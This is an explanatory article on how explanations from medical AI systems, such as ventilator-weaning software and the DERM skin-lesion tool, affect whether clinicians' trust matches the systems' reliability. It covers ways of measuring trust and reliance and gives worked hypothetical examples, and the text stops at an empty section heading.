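# Explainability and calibrated clinician trust in autonomous medical systems

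## Autonomous medical systems, clinicians and kinds of explanation

An autonomous medical system is software or a machine that carries out a clinical task with little or no human decision at each step. Examples include ventilators that adjust themselves and software that sorts photographs of suspicious moles. Many more products are semi-autonomous, which means they make recommendations and a doctor or nurse decides. Much of this software is built with machine learning, which derives rules from the records of past patients, and its users often cannot see how it arrives at an answer. Engineers and regulators commonly propose explainability, a system's ability to give people understandable reasons for its outputs, as the remedy.

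In the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant in Bradford, England, describes using an automated system designed to wean a patient off a ventilator. He tries it every few weeks, but no session has lasted beyond four hours. Each time, the machine eventually makes a change that he can't make sense of and gives no reason for it, so he switches it off.

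Weaning a patient too early or too late can cause harm. *Contextual design requirements for decision-support tools involved in weaning patients* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which Lawton co-wrote, reports that 10 to 20% of planned extubations (removals of the breathing tube) fail. Putting the tube back is associated with longer stays and higher mortality, while leaving it in too long exposes the patient to pneumonia and muscle weakness. Clinicians also have little agreement on how best to wean, so when the machine does something odd, Lawton has no agreed standard to judge it by. The step may have been a mistake or a good decision that he did not recognise, and by switching the machine off he loses the chance to find out.

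If the machine had displayed a reason, Lawton might well have left it on, since he says that explanations from a different system, a York-built predictor of readiness for weaning, make him "far more likely to trust" it. But his willingness to leave the machine on would not show that he had a good reason to do so. A good reason has to bear on whether the machine's next step is right for this patient, and a display can reassure a doctor without doing that.

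### From advice to action without review

Ventilator-weaning software alone covers much of the range of autonomy. *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* (Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues, 2024) studied the BEACON Caresystem in five British intensive care units. BEACON is an open-loop system, which means that it gives advice at the bedside and a clinician decides what to do with the ventilator.

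INTELLiVENT-ASV closes the loop. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical-care website's review of a trial, sets out how it works. A clinician picks targets for the patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide, with presets for conditions such as brain injury, and the ventilator then adjusts breath size, breathing rate, oxygen and pressure continuously to meet them. As the patient starts to breathe unaided the machine lowers its support, and it restores the earlier level if breathing falters or oxygen drops. Staff can override the settings at any time, and they decide when the tube comes out. This is action under supervision. Sinnige and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, compared it with careful manual care in 1,201 patients and found no gain: a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator in the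 first 28, against 16.3. (The University of York does not name the product that Lawton tries, which may be a different one.)

DERM is the clearest case of a system acting without clinician review. It analyses images of skin lesions after a referral for suspected cancer, and if it classifies a lesion as benign, the NHS can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing them. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England were to start using DERM that autumn. Only three years earlier, *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (National Engineering Policy Centre, 2023) stated that no healthcare system was yet operating autonomously, and gave DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, as an example of decision support with a clinician double-checking the output.

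The same software can sit at different points on the range, depending on what a hospital or a regulator arranges around it. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises a new site to consider having a clinician read each case again at first, and to move to autonomous use once it has confidence in its local practice. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), from the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, permits DERM only while the NHS goes on collecting evidence about it. In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions under a state waiver. Doctors reviewed every order in the first phase, but the company expected to drop that review soon, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

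The word "autonomous" is used inconsistently, which causes some confusion. The American Medical Association's taxonomy for billing codes, *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, applies it to any software that reaches a clinical conclusion by itself. Level I software gives advice that a physician must accept or reject. Level II software must leave a reasonable chance to stop an action before it happens. Level III software starts treatment or tests automatically and continues unless a physician steps in. Under the taxonomy, physicians should still oversee the performance of Level III software, typically over many interventions rather than one at a time.

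### What makes a model opaque

Lawton complained that he did not know how the machine had reached its decision. In machine learning, the usual cause of this problem is the form of the model. A neural network passes a patient's data through thousands or millions of learned numbers, and the output depends on all of them together. An engineer can print every number and still be unable to give a doctor a reason for the output. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, group large collections of decision trees with neural networks in this respect.

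A system can be opaque to its user even when its workings can be explained. INTELLiVENT chooses breath size and rate with physiological formulas that minimise the work of breathing, so an engineer could in principle explain each change. This does not help a nurse who sees only that a setting has changed. A manufacturer may also keep a simple model secret.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

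In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues use a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the act of following the system's output or letting it act. (Some researchers, including Browne and colleagues, use "reliance" only for asking for a recommendation and "compliance" for following it.) A system is trustworthy if it performs well enough, on this task and for these patients, to merit reliance, regardless of the doctor's attitude.

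The closed-loop ventilation trial shows how far reliance and trust can differ. Patients in the automated group spent a median of 96% of their hours in the assigned mode, a great deal of reliance compared with Lawton's four hours. But the trial protocol called for it, so the figure doesn't measure whether the staff trusted the machine. Doctors can also have worse reasons for relying on a system they don't trust. The National Engineering Policy Centre warns that they may go along with a system because they fear a lawsuit if they ignore it and the patient comes to harm. In the other direction, Browne and colleagues cite a survey about BoneXpert, software built to automate estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray. Of the radiologists who use it, 82% still assess the images themselves to some degree.

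The trial bears on the machine's trustworthiness, since patients did about as well under it as under careful staff. That result applies only to patients like those enrolled, and the investigators excluded people with a body mass index above 40 and people with neuromuscular diseases that can prolong ventilation.

Overreliance means following output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Lawton's habit of switching off could be underreliance or good sense, depending on facts about the machine that he does not know. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer without looking for evidence against it, is a common cause of overreliance.

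### Six explanations for one patient

"Explanation" can mean several different things, which an invented case helps to distinguish. Mrs A, who is 64, has spent five days on a ventilator with pneumonia. She takes 24 breaths a minute of 0.4 litres each, so her rapid shallow breathing index is 24 divided by 0.4, or 60, well below the 105 that Hughes and colleagues list among the criteria for extubation. She is awake and needs little extra oxygen, but the physiotherapist has noticed a weak cough and a lot of secretions. Hughes and colleagues note that such a patient may do well at first and then fail rapidly as the secretions build up. The hospital's software, which does not use cough strength as an input, estimates her chance of staying off the ventilator at 79% and recommends extubation for anything above 70%.

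If the software is an interpretable model, the model is its own explanation. It might be this equation, with invented weights:

log-odds of success = 4.0 − 0.03 × index − 0.1 × PEEP − 0.06 × days on the ventilator

PEEP is the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths, and Mrs A's is 6. The sum comes to 1.3, which converts to 79%. Her doctor can redo the arithmetic by hand and see that the equation has no term for coughing. The equation doesn't show whether 0.03 is the right weight for patients like Mrs A, which has to be checked against test data. Jia and colleagues caution that even models of this kind become hard to read when they have too many inputs, or inputs of very mixed types.

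Now suppose that the 79% came from a neural network. The doctor then needs some further procedure to get an explanation out of it.

Feature importance scores each input's contribution to a prediction. SHAP, a popular method, treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as their joint winnings. It credits each input with its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the inputs could join the game. For Mrs A, the result might start from an average patient's 60%, add 14 points for her breathing index, 6 for her low need for oxygen and 3 for her blood pressure, and subtract 4 for her days on the ventilator. The doctor can see which measurements most affected the output and object if the top one is clinically absurd, but she can't tell from the scores whether any of them causes success. Her patient's cough has no score, and the list doesn't show that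 it is missing.

A saliency map does a similar job for images. Suppose the network also reads Mrs A's chest X-ray. The map might highlight the base of her right lung, because changes to that part of the image shift the output most. This is somewhat reassuring, since the highlighted area is where she had pneumonia and not the corner of the film. But the map doesn't show what the network detected there. It would highlight the same area whether the network had detected a clearing infection or had detected a lingering shadow and counted it against her.

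A counterfactual explanation gives the inputs that would have to differ for the output to change. The day before, Mrs A was taking 32 breaths a minute of 0.33 litres each, and the software put her chances at 56%. It would have recommended extubation if she had been taking 24 breaths a minute of the same size. Lawton likes explanations of this kind because they can prompt him to think about how to get a patient into the required state. But a dose of an opioid would also slow her breathing to 24, and the software would then recommend extubation even though Mrs A would be, if anything, less ready to breathe alone. The counterfactual only describes how the model responds to a number, so the doctor has to use knowledge of physiology to judge whether a way of changing that number would help the patient.

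The software could instead show the five past patients whom the model rates most similar to Mrs A, four of whom stayed off the ventilator. Doctors already reason from remembered patients, so they would need little training to use this. However, the model compares patients only on its own inputs, and all five may have had a strong cough. Five patients are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of 30% or of 99%.

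Last, a language model can write out reasoning in prose, for instance that Mrs A is alert, breathes slowly and deeply and needs little oxygen, so extubation is reasonable. If it has the free-text notes, it may also pick up the physiotherapist's remark, which a table of measurements omits. Unlike the other five kinds of explanation, this gives the doctor an argument she can check line by line against the chart. However, the argument is not a record of the computation, because a language model produces its rationale as it produces any other text. Even a sensible rationale may have had little to do with the recommendation.

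### Explainability and transparency

Mrs A's doctor most needs to know that the software takes no account of coughing. She could learn this from a decent description of the product, without any explanation of the 79%. This is the difference between transparency and explainability. British, American and Canadian regulators define both in *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), published by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and devices. Transparency is the degree to which the people concerned receive appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Logic means how the device reached an output, and explainability is the degree to which a person can understand an account of that logic. Explainability is therefore one part of transparency, and a device without it can still come with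 plenty of other information, such as descriptions of the data behind the model, summaries of clinical studies, known ways of failing, and the groups of patients whom the data represent poorly.

For example, NHS England recommends that a clinician review DERM's cases a second time whenever the patient has black or brown skin, throughout the three years of evidence collection. DERM's results in these patients have so far been similar to its results in everyone else, but there is less evidence for them because skin cancer is rarer among them and they make up fewer of the cases to date. Clinicians could see this gap from a count of past cases by skin colour, but not from a saliency map of one patient's mole, however accurate.

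## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Browne and colleagues use a definition of trust from engineering, which is also the source of the idea that people can trust a machine too much as well as too little. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on pilots, factory operators and others who work with automatic systems, and asked why they so often rely on these systems badly. Lee and See call overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse. In one case of misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. An example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

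In their account, beliefs affect behaviour through trust. For example, a nurse forms beliefs about a ventilator from her own experience and from what colleagues tell her. Those beliefs shape her trust, and her trust inclines her to leave the machine running. Whether she does also depends on factors such as her workload, the effort of setting the machine up and her confidence in her own skill. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to take manual control.

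Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers intended it to do. An explanation of a single output, such as the SHAP scores for Mrs A, gives information about process. A count of DERM's past results by skin colour gives information about performance, and a statement that a weaning tool suits only certain patients gives information about purpose.

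Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", because trust does not track capability closely on its own. A system's worst behavior affects trust more than its usual good performance. A small fault with unpredictable results lowers trust more than a large but constant one, and people will keep using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Surface features also matter. People relied more on a system that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic. Lawton's experience with the ventilator fits the first of these findings, since one baffling step is enough to end a session, regardless of what the machine did in the hours before.

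Researchers in health informatics have applied this advice to medicine, arguing that clinicians' trust should rest on a tool's purpose, its process and its performance in the setting at hand. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reached the same position after reviewing 45 studies of clinicians. Wrong advice often lowered clinicians' performance, and clinicians at every level of experience could fail to spot it. If clinicians can miss wrong advice, anything that raises their trust in all of a system's advice will also lead them to accept more of the wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues add that the right amount of trust depends on the clinician. A system that is right 80% of the time deserves more reliance from a trainee who is right 60% of the time than from a consultant who is right 90% of the time.

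### The right level and the right cases

Calibration in this sense concerns the level of trust. Lee and See name two further properties, resolution and specificity, which describe how trust varies. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. Suppose weaning software is right for 95% of patients recovering from surgery and for 65% of patients with muscle weakness. A doctor who trusts it almost equally in both groups has poor resolution, even if her average level of trust is about right. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A nurse with high specificity might trust a ventilator's control of oxygen but not its weaning steps, and might trust the weaning steps less on a day when the patient's secretions have built up.

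A clinician's overall level of trust can match a system's reliability even if she can't tell its good outputs from its bad ones. For example, a system might answer a yes/no question, such as whether a patient is ready for extubation, correctly in 80 cases out of 100. A doctor who knows this figure and accepts 80 answers at random relies on the system as often as it is right. On average, she will make 68 correct decisions, accepting 64 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. If she accepted every answer, she would make 80.

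*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, but is more accurate on some kinds of case than on others. If an explanation reveals this pattern, users can anticipate when the model will be correct, even though its accuracy has not changed. In an extreme case, a model might be right about every patient under 65 and wrong about every older one. A doctor who knew this could always get the right answer by following the model for younger patients and reversing its answer for older ones.

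Appropriate reliance also depends on what the clinician does. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, defines it as distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting on that distinction. A junior doctor who suspects that the software is wrong but follows its advice anyway meets only the first condition.

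### A worked example

The table shows a hypothetical system used on 100 cases at each of two hospitals. Accepting a wrong answer counts as three units of harm, and rejecting a right answer counts as one.

| Situation | Right answers from the system | Clinicians accept right answers | Clinicians accept wrong answers | Answers accepted in total | Correct decisions | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
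| First hospital, no explanation | 80 | 80% | 40% | 72 | 76 | 40 |
| First hospital, with explanation | 80 | 90% | 70% | 86 | 78 | 50 |
| Second hospital, no explanation | 60 | 80% | 40% | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Second hospital, with explanation | 60 | 90% | 70% | 82 | 66 | 90 |
| First hospital, clinicians better at spotting errors | 80 | 90% | 20% | 76 | 88 | 20 |

In the first row, clinicians accept 64 of the 80 right answers and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 76 correct decisions. Rejecting the other 16 right answers causes 16 units of harm, and accepting the other 8 wrong ones causes 24. The explanation makes clinicians more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. They accept 8 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, so correct decisions increase by 2 but harm increases by 10 units.

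The second hospital uses the same software, but its patients differ from those in the training data and the system is right in only 60 cases. The clinicians react to the explanation exactly as before, but they now make 6 fewer correct decisions with it than without it. In the last row, the first hospital has found some way to make the system's wrong answers look wrong to clinicians, and both measures improve greatly.

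In general, let N be the number of cases and p the share in which the system is right. Let a be the share of right answers that clinicians accept, w the share of wrong answers that they accept, and k the harm of accepting a wrong answer relative to rejecting a right one. Then:

correct decisions = N × [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)]

weighted harm = N × [p × (1 − a) + k × (1 − p) × w]

Suppose an explanation makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice and 30 points more likely to accept wrong advice. It increases the number of correct decisions only if the system is right more than 75% of the time. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the explanation reduces harm only if the system is right more than 90% of the time. To judge whether such an explanation is worth having, we need to know how accurate the system is for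 the patients in question.

The formula assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong answer arrives at the right one. This holds for a yes/no question, but a clinician who rejects a wrong dose may pick another wrong dose. If only half of these rejections led to the right decision, the first hospital would make 70 correct decisions without the explanation and 75 with it. The explanation would look better than it does under the formula's assumption because rejecting a wrong answer would lead to the right decision less often.

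The case for trusting such a system completely holds only where the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. If a system outperforms its users and they can't tell its mistakes from its successes, their overrides mostly make decisions worse. Clinicians at the first hospital would make 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer, more than in either of the first two rows, but this would produce 60 units of harm, against 40 in the first row.

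*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small experimental gain like the one in the table. Natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably improve participants' ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

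### Warranted trust

Trust can match a system's reliability by luck. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a good visual interface. This user will often be right, because good interfaces and good models both cost money and so tend to go together, but the interface doesn't make the model accurate. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They define trustworthiness as the capacity to keep to a stated "contract", such as performing equally well for patients of different races.

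This definition suggests a test in which the experimenter measures people's trust in a model, makes the model worse or better, and measures their trust again. If a doctor trusts a degraded version of the software as much as the original, her trust was based on something other than the software's quality. The same reasoning applies to distrust, which Jacovi and colleagues consider desirable when a system's failings cause it.

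They describe two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, and it requires that the user understands how the model really works and that this matches her idea of sound reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, such as its results on a test set or its record since a hospital began using it. An explanation can help build intrinsic trust, but only if both of its conditions hold. A fluent but inaccurate account of the model doesn't meet the first. Mrs A's son can read the equation for her chances, but he has no idea what PEEP should do, so he can't judge whether the reasoning is sound and the second condition isn't met.

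Extrinsic trust, too, requires an evaluation that resembles the cases in which people will rely on the system. In the worked example, a test at the first hospital would mislead clinicians at the second.

Much of the trust that clinicians place in real products might not pass the experimental test. Browne and colleagues note that clinicians may trust an AI because they value the brand, and that a respected colleague who champions a product raises others' expectations of it. Such trust could easily persist after a bad software update, at least until patients were harmed. Browne and colleagues also describe pathologists who wanted to know the number and types of cases used to train a system. This is a better basis for trust because the training data affect how well the system performs.

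Warranted trust and calibrated trust can differ, although Jacovi and colleagues treat the terms as near synonyms. A doctor may lower her trust each time the software gets worse and still trust it too much throughout, so her trust is responsive but badly calibrated. Conversely, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that appropriate trust need not be warranted, as when a user trusts a good model because of its interface. That trust matches the model's quality only until the model or the patients change.

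### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting a machine. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine with a patient who trusts his doctor of 15 years. Both depend on someone's behaviour, but only the patient counts on the doctor's goodwill and could hold her to an obligation. An AI system has no goodwill, and it makes no sense to blame one for a missed diagnosis. On this view, people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and patients may lose something if their doctors defer to it.

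In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) object to trust on political grounds. They argue that governments and companies ask the public to trust medical AI without giving them reason to, which leaves people exposed if a company lets them down. They prefer reliance backed by enforceable regulation and clear accountability.

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by taking reliance as the basic idea and treating trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. Roughly, someone who relies on a system and makes little effort to monitor it has a high level of trust. The radiologists who use BoneXpert but still assess the X-rays themselves would, on this account, rely on it with limited trust.

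The dispute over whether clinicians can trust AI systems or only rely on them matters for what patients can expect from their doctors and for who answers for mistakes, but much less for calibration. Trust as Lee and See define it requires only an expectation that the system will help, without assuming goodwill, and Hatherley agrees that AI systems can be reliable. On either view, a clinician can depend on a system more or less than its performance justifies.

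### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used survey items or other self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 used a calibration metric, such as the rate of appropriate trust. Some studies used more than one method.

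Questionnaires are a reasonable way to measure an attitude, but a higher trust score does not show whether trust has moved closer to the system's real reliability or further from it. A single rating also hides variation between cases. A doctor who would trust the weaning software for most patients, but not for one with a weak cough, has to average the two. And scores predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they accounted for 18% of the variation in people's agreement with AI advice. Lee and See cite an experiment on monitoring automation in which, surprisingly, people whom a questionnaire had classed as highly complacent detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while the others detected only 18.7%.

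Agreement rates record how often the clinician's decision matches the system's output. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 18 measured what clinicians did, and 8 of these used agreement. Agreement is easy to count without knowing the right answer, but it therefore doesn't separate agreement with correct outputs from agreement with wrong ones. In the worked example, agreement at the first hospital rises from 72% to 86% with the explanation, but only to 76% when clinicians get better at spotting errors. A manager who chose between the two by agreement would pick the explanation, which results in two and a half times as much harm. Two studies in the review looked only at agreement with wrong advice, which does measure overreliance, but a clinician who rejected every output would get a perfect score.

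A clinician who agrees with the system might have reached the same conclusion unaided. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers ask for a decision, show the system's output and then ask again. For yes/no decisions, they count how often clinicians switch. For quantities, they can use weight on advice, which is the change in the clinician's answer divided by the difference between the first answer and the system's recommendation. A doctor who first chooses a dose of 10 mg, sees a recommendation of 20 mg and settles on 15 mg has a weight of 0.5. The weight is the same whether 20 mg is the correct dose or a dangerous one. Asking for a decision first may also change the behaviour under study, because committing to a judgement before seeing the advice can reduce overreliance.

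In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that add the missing information about correctness. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person stays right.

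Suppose a doctor judges 100 patients before seeing the output of a system that is right about 80 of them. Among those 80, she was initially wrong about 20 and switches to the system's correct answer for 15, so her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 75%. Among the 20 patients the system gets wrong, she was initially right about 10 and keeps her answer for 6, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 60%. If she also keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with her, she finishes with 81 correct decisions, up from 70 on her own.

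A single figure would hide the trade-off between relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants were more likely to accept good corrections when explanations included examples than when they were based on features alone, which meant a higher RAIR. However, they were also more likely to abandon their own correct answers than participants who received no explanation, which meant a lower RSR.

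Both measures cover only the cases in which the person and the system initially disagree, which are 30 of the 100 patients in the example. They exclude the 10 patients about whom both were wrong, although an explanation that exposed the system's error might have helped the person correct some of those decisions. The measures also give every mistake the same weight and require a known right answer, which is hard to establish for a decision such as when to extubate. Numerical estimates can be wrong by different amounts, so the measures need adapting for them, as researchers did in a study of sonographers.

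Strong and colleagues recommend combining ratings of trust, observations of behaviour, and metrics that link reliance to correctness. Only 5 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review came close, measuring clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, doubt that even a full set would be enough, because measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when a system is useful to clinicians. For instance, weaning software might prompt a doctor to examine Mrs A's cough and so make a better decision, even if the doctor then agrees with the software less often.

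All the behavioural measures start from advice that someone follows or rejects. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose that when a system raises no alert, clinicians take the silence as reassurance and look less carefully, a tendency they call AI omission trust. Their example is software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it misses a nodule, the radiologist sees "no findings", examines the film less closely and misses the nodule too. Karraz and Shahin have not yet tested this hypothesis. If they are right, such errors will be hard to find afterwards, because the hospital's records will show only that a radiologist missed a nodule.

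## The argument that explanation gives clinicians reason to trust

Much research on explainable medical software starts from the idea that clinicians distrust what they cannot see into. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe the lack of explanations as one of the main barriers to using AI in clinics. Getting from there to justified trust takes four premises:

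1. Clinicians will not rely on a system whose reasons they cannot see.
2. An explanation shows those reasons.
3. Seeing the reasons makes clinicians more willing to rely on the system.
4. The added willingness follows the system's reliability.

Conclusion: explanation is a basis for justified trust.

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that clinicians will use explained software more than unexplained software. That is enough for anyone who mainly wants clinicians to use the software, so premise 4 is easy to leave out. But all three premises could be true of a weaning tool that was no better than chance. Doctors who refused to use it while it was opaque might read an accurate account of how it worked, find the account plausible, and begin to trust the tool and follow its advice, with no better reason to do so than before.

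Wider use can still be good for patients if the system outperforms the clinicians who use it. In that case, its measured performance justifies relying on it, and the explanation only helps to overcome the clinicians' reluctance.

Premise 4 could apply to individual cases or to whole systems. If willingness follows reliability from case to case, an explanation should widen the gap between the share of right answers that clinicians accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. In the worked example, the hypothetical explanation narrowed that gap from 40 percentage points to 20, so it satisfied premise 3 but violated premise 4 read this way. The premise could still hold for whole systems. If bad systems tend to produce explanations that look bad to clinicians, explanations will raise trust in good systems more than in bad ones, even if nobody can identify the individual errors.

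### Why a clinician might want reasons

One argument is that an explanation lets a clinician compare the system's reasons with her own. In the early study *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency staff imagined a patient who looked well but whom the software ranked as high risk. The clinicians repeatedly asked which measurements the prediction was based on, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially where the two disagreed.

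This is probably the best support for premise 4. A doctor and software have different information and make different mistakes, and a list of the software's inputs can show the doctor where they differ and move her towards the right answer. If the cardiac arrest alarm depends on a potassium level from a blood sample she knows was spoiled, she can discount the alarm. If it depends on a slow fall in blood pressure that she had overlooked, she should go to the bedside.

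The comparison can also become a test of whether the software agrees with the doctor. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), domain experts tended to trust explanations that matched their own expectations, whereas laypeople tended to go by how faithfully the explanation reflected the model. A doctor's expectations are usually sound, so an explanation that contradicts them may well reveal a bad model. But a doctor who trusts the software only when its reasoning matches hers will discount it when it has detected something she missed, which is when it could help her most.

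A closely related reason for trust is that explanations can help clinicians detect errors. Haas and colleagues argue that explanations allow a local plausibility check, in which clinicians look for misleading patterns and decide when to override the output. A radiologist who sees that a saliency map highlights a label in the corner of the film, for example, has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. However, the check catches only errors that show up in the explanation, so the software that failed to account for Mrs A's weak cough would pass it.

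According to the accountability argument, a clinician must answer for her decisions to the patient's family, her employer and sometimes a court. "The software recommended it" is a poor defence, so she needs reasons she can defend, and she can't adopt the software's reasons without seeing them. It also seems unfair to blame her for following an output she had no means of assessing. The EU's AI Act reflects part of this argument. As Haas and colleagues describe it, the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their outputs and step in when necessary.

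Clinicians worry about blame. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* is based on interviews with 22 professionals, who were reluctant to rely on AI tools without clear governance, documentation procedures and legal responsibility. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviewees largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

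These are complaints about institutions, and a list of SHAP scores would not settle who is liable. Clinicians also don't always need to know a system's internal reasons to defend relying on it. A doctor who acts on a blood test usually can't describe the chemistry inside the analyser, and if challenged she would point to the laboratory's quality control. A reason can also be easy to defend and still be wrong. If an explanation gives a doctor a respectable-sounding reason for a bad decision, it protects her but not the patient, and it may make her more willing to take the risk.

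Doctors also have a duty to explain treatment to their patients. The Toronto clinicians saw explainability largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) adds that patients must also decide whether to trust their physician's reliance on the system. The paper therefore calls for explanations that suit both groups. A single display may not suit both. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study using clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals.

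A doctor owes the patient the medical reasons for a treatment, which may differ from the software's computation. Mrs A's son needs to hear why the tube should come out now, what could go wrong and what the alternative is. Her doctor could explain all of this without knowing how the software arrived at 79%, and could also tell him how often it has been right about similar patients.

### Do clinicians refuse to rely on opaque systems?

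Many clinicians say they would trust an AI system more if they understood its reasoning. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. An emergency physician in the same study said that a neural network "needs to at least make logical sense".

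In practice, though, people use AI systems that don't explain their outputs. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used. Most of the rest apparently used AI routinely without explanations. Hospitals let DERM discharge patients even though no clinician reviews its reasons in each case. Doctors accepted treatments they could not fully explain well before machine learning. Psychiatrists, for example, have prescribed lithium for decades on the evidence that it works, without a settled account of how.

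Clinicians also have other reasons to rely on a tool. Those interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues cared about measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that a tool detects) when they first adopted a tool, but they kept using it only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients. They would even accept a model with poor accuracy if they knew why it fell short. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, although the professionals consistently asked for explanations too. Respondents in *Is accuracy enough?*, a study of clinical neurophysiology, likewise stressed documented performance and representative training data, and also mentioned transparency.

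Clinicians' trust also depends on the stakes. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched psychologists at a Danish online clinic try out a model that predicts which of four treatment programmes suits a patient. The psychologists were prepared to rely on it for low-risk work, such as screening a patient's answers before the interview, provided safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk were in place. They were not ready to rely on it for more complex cases, so their trust had fairly high specificity, in Lee and See's terms. They also wanted continuing evaluation data to maintain that trust.

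Premise 1 is therefore false as a general statement, but many clinicians do hesitate to rely on an opaque system for a serious decision when they have little other evidence that it works. That weaker claim is still a reason to provide explanations, and equally a reason to provide the other evidence.

### Do explanations make clinicians more willing to rely?

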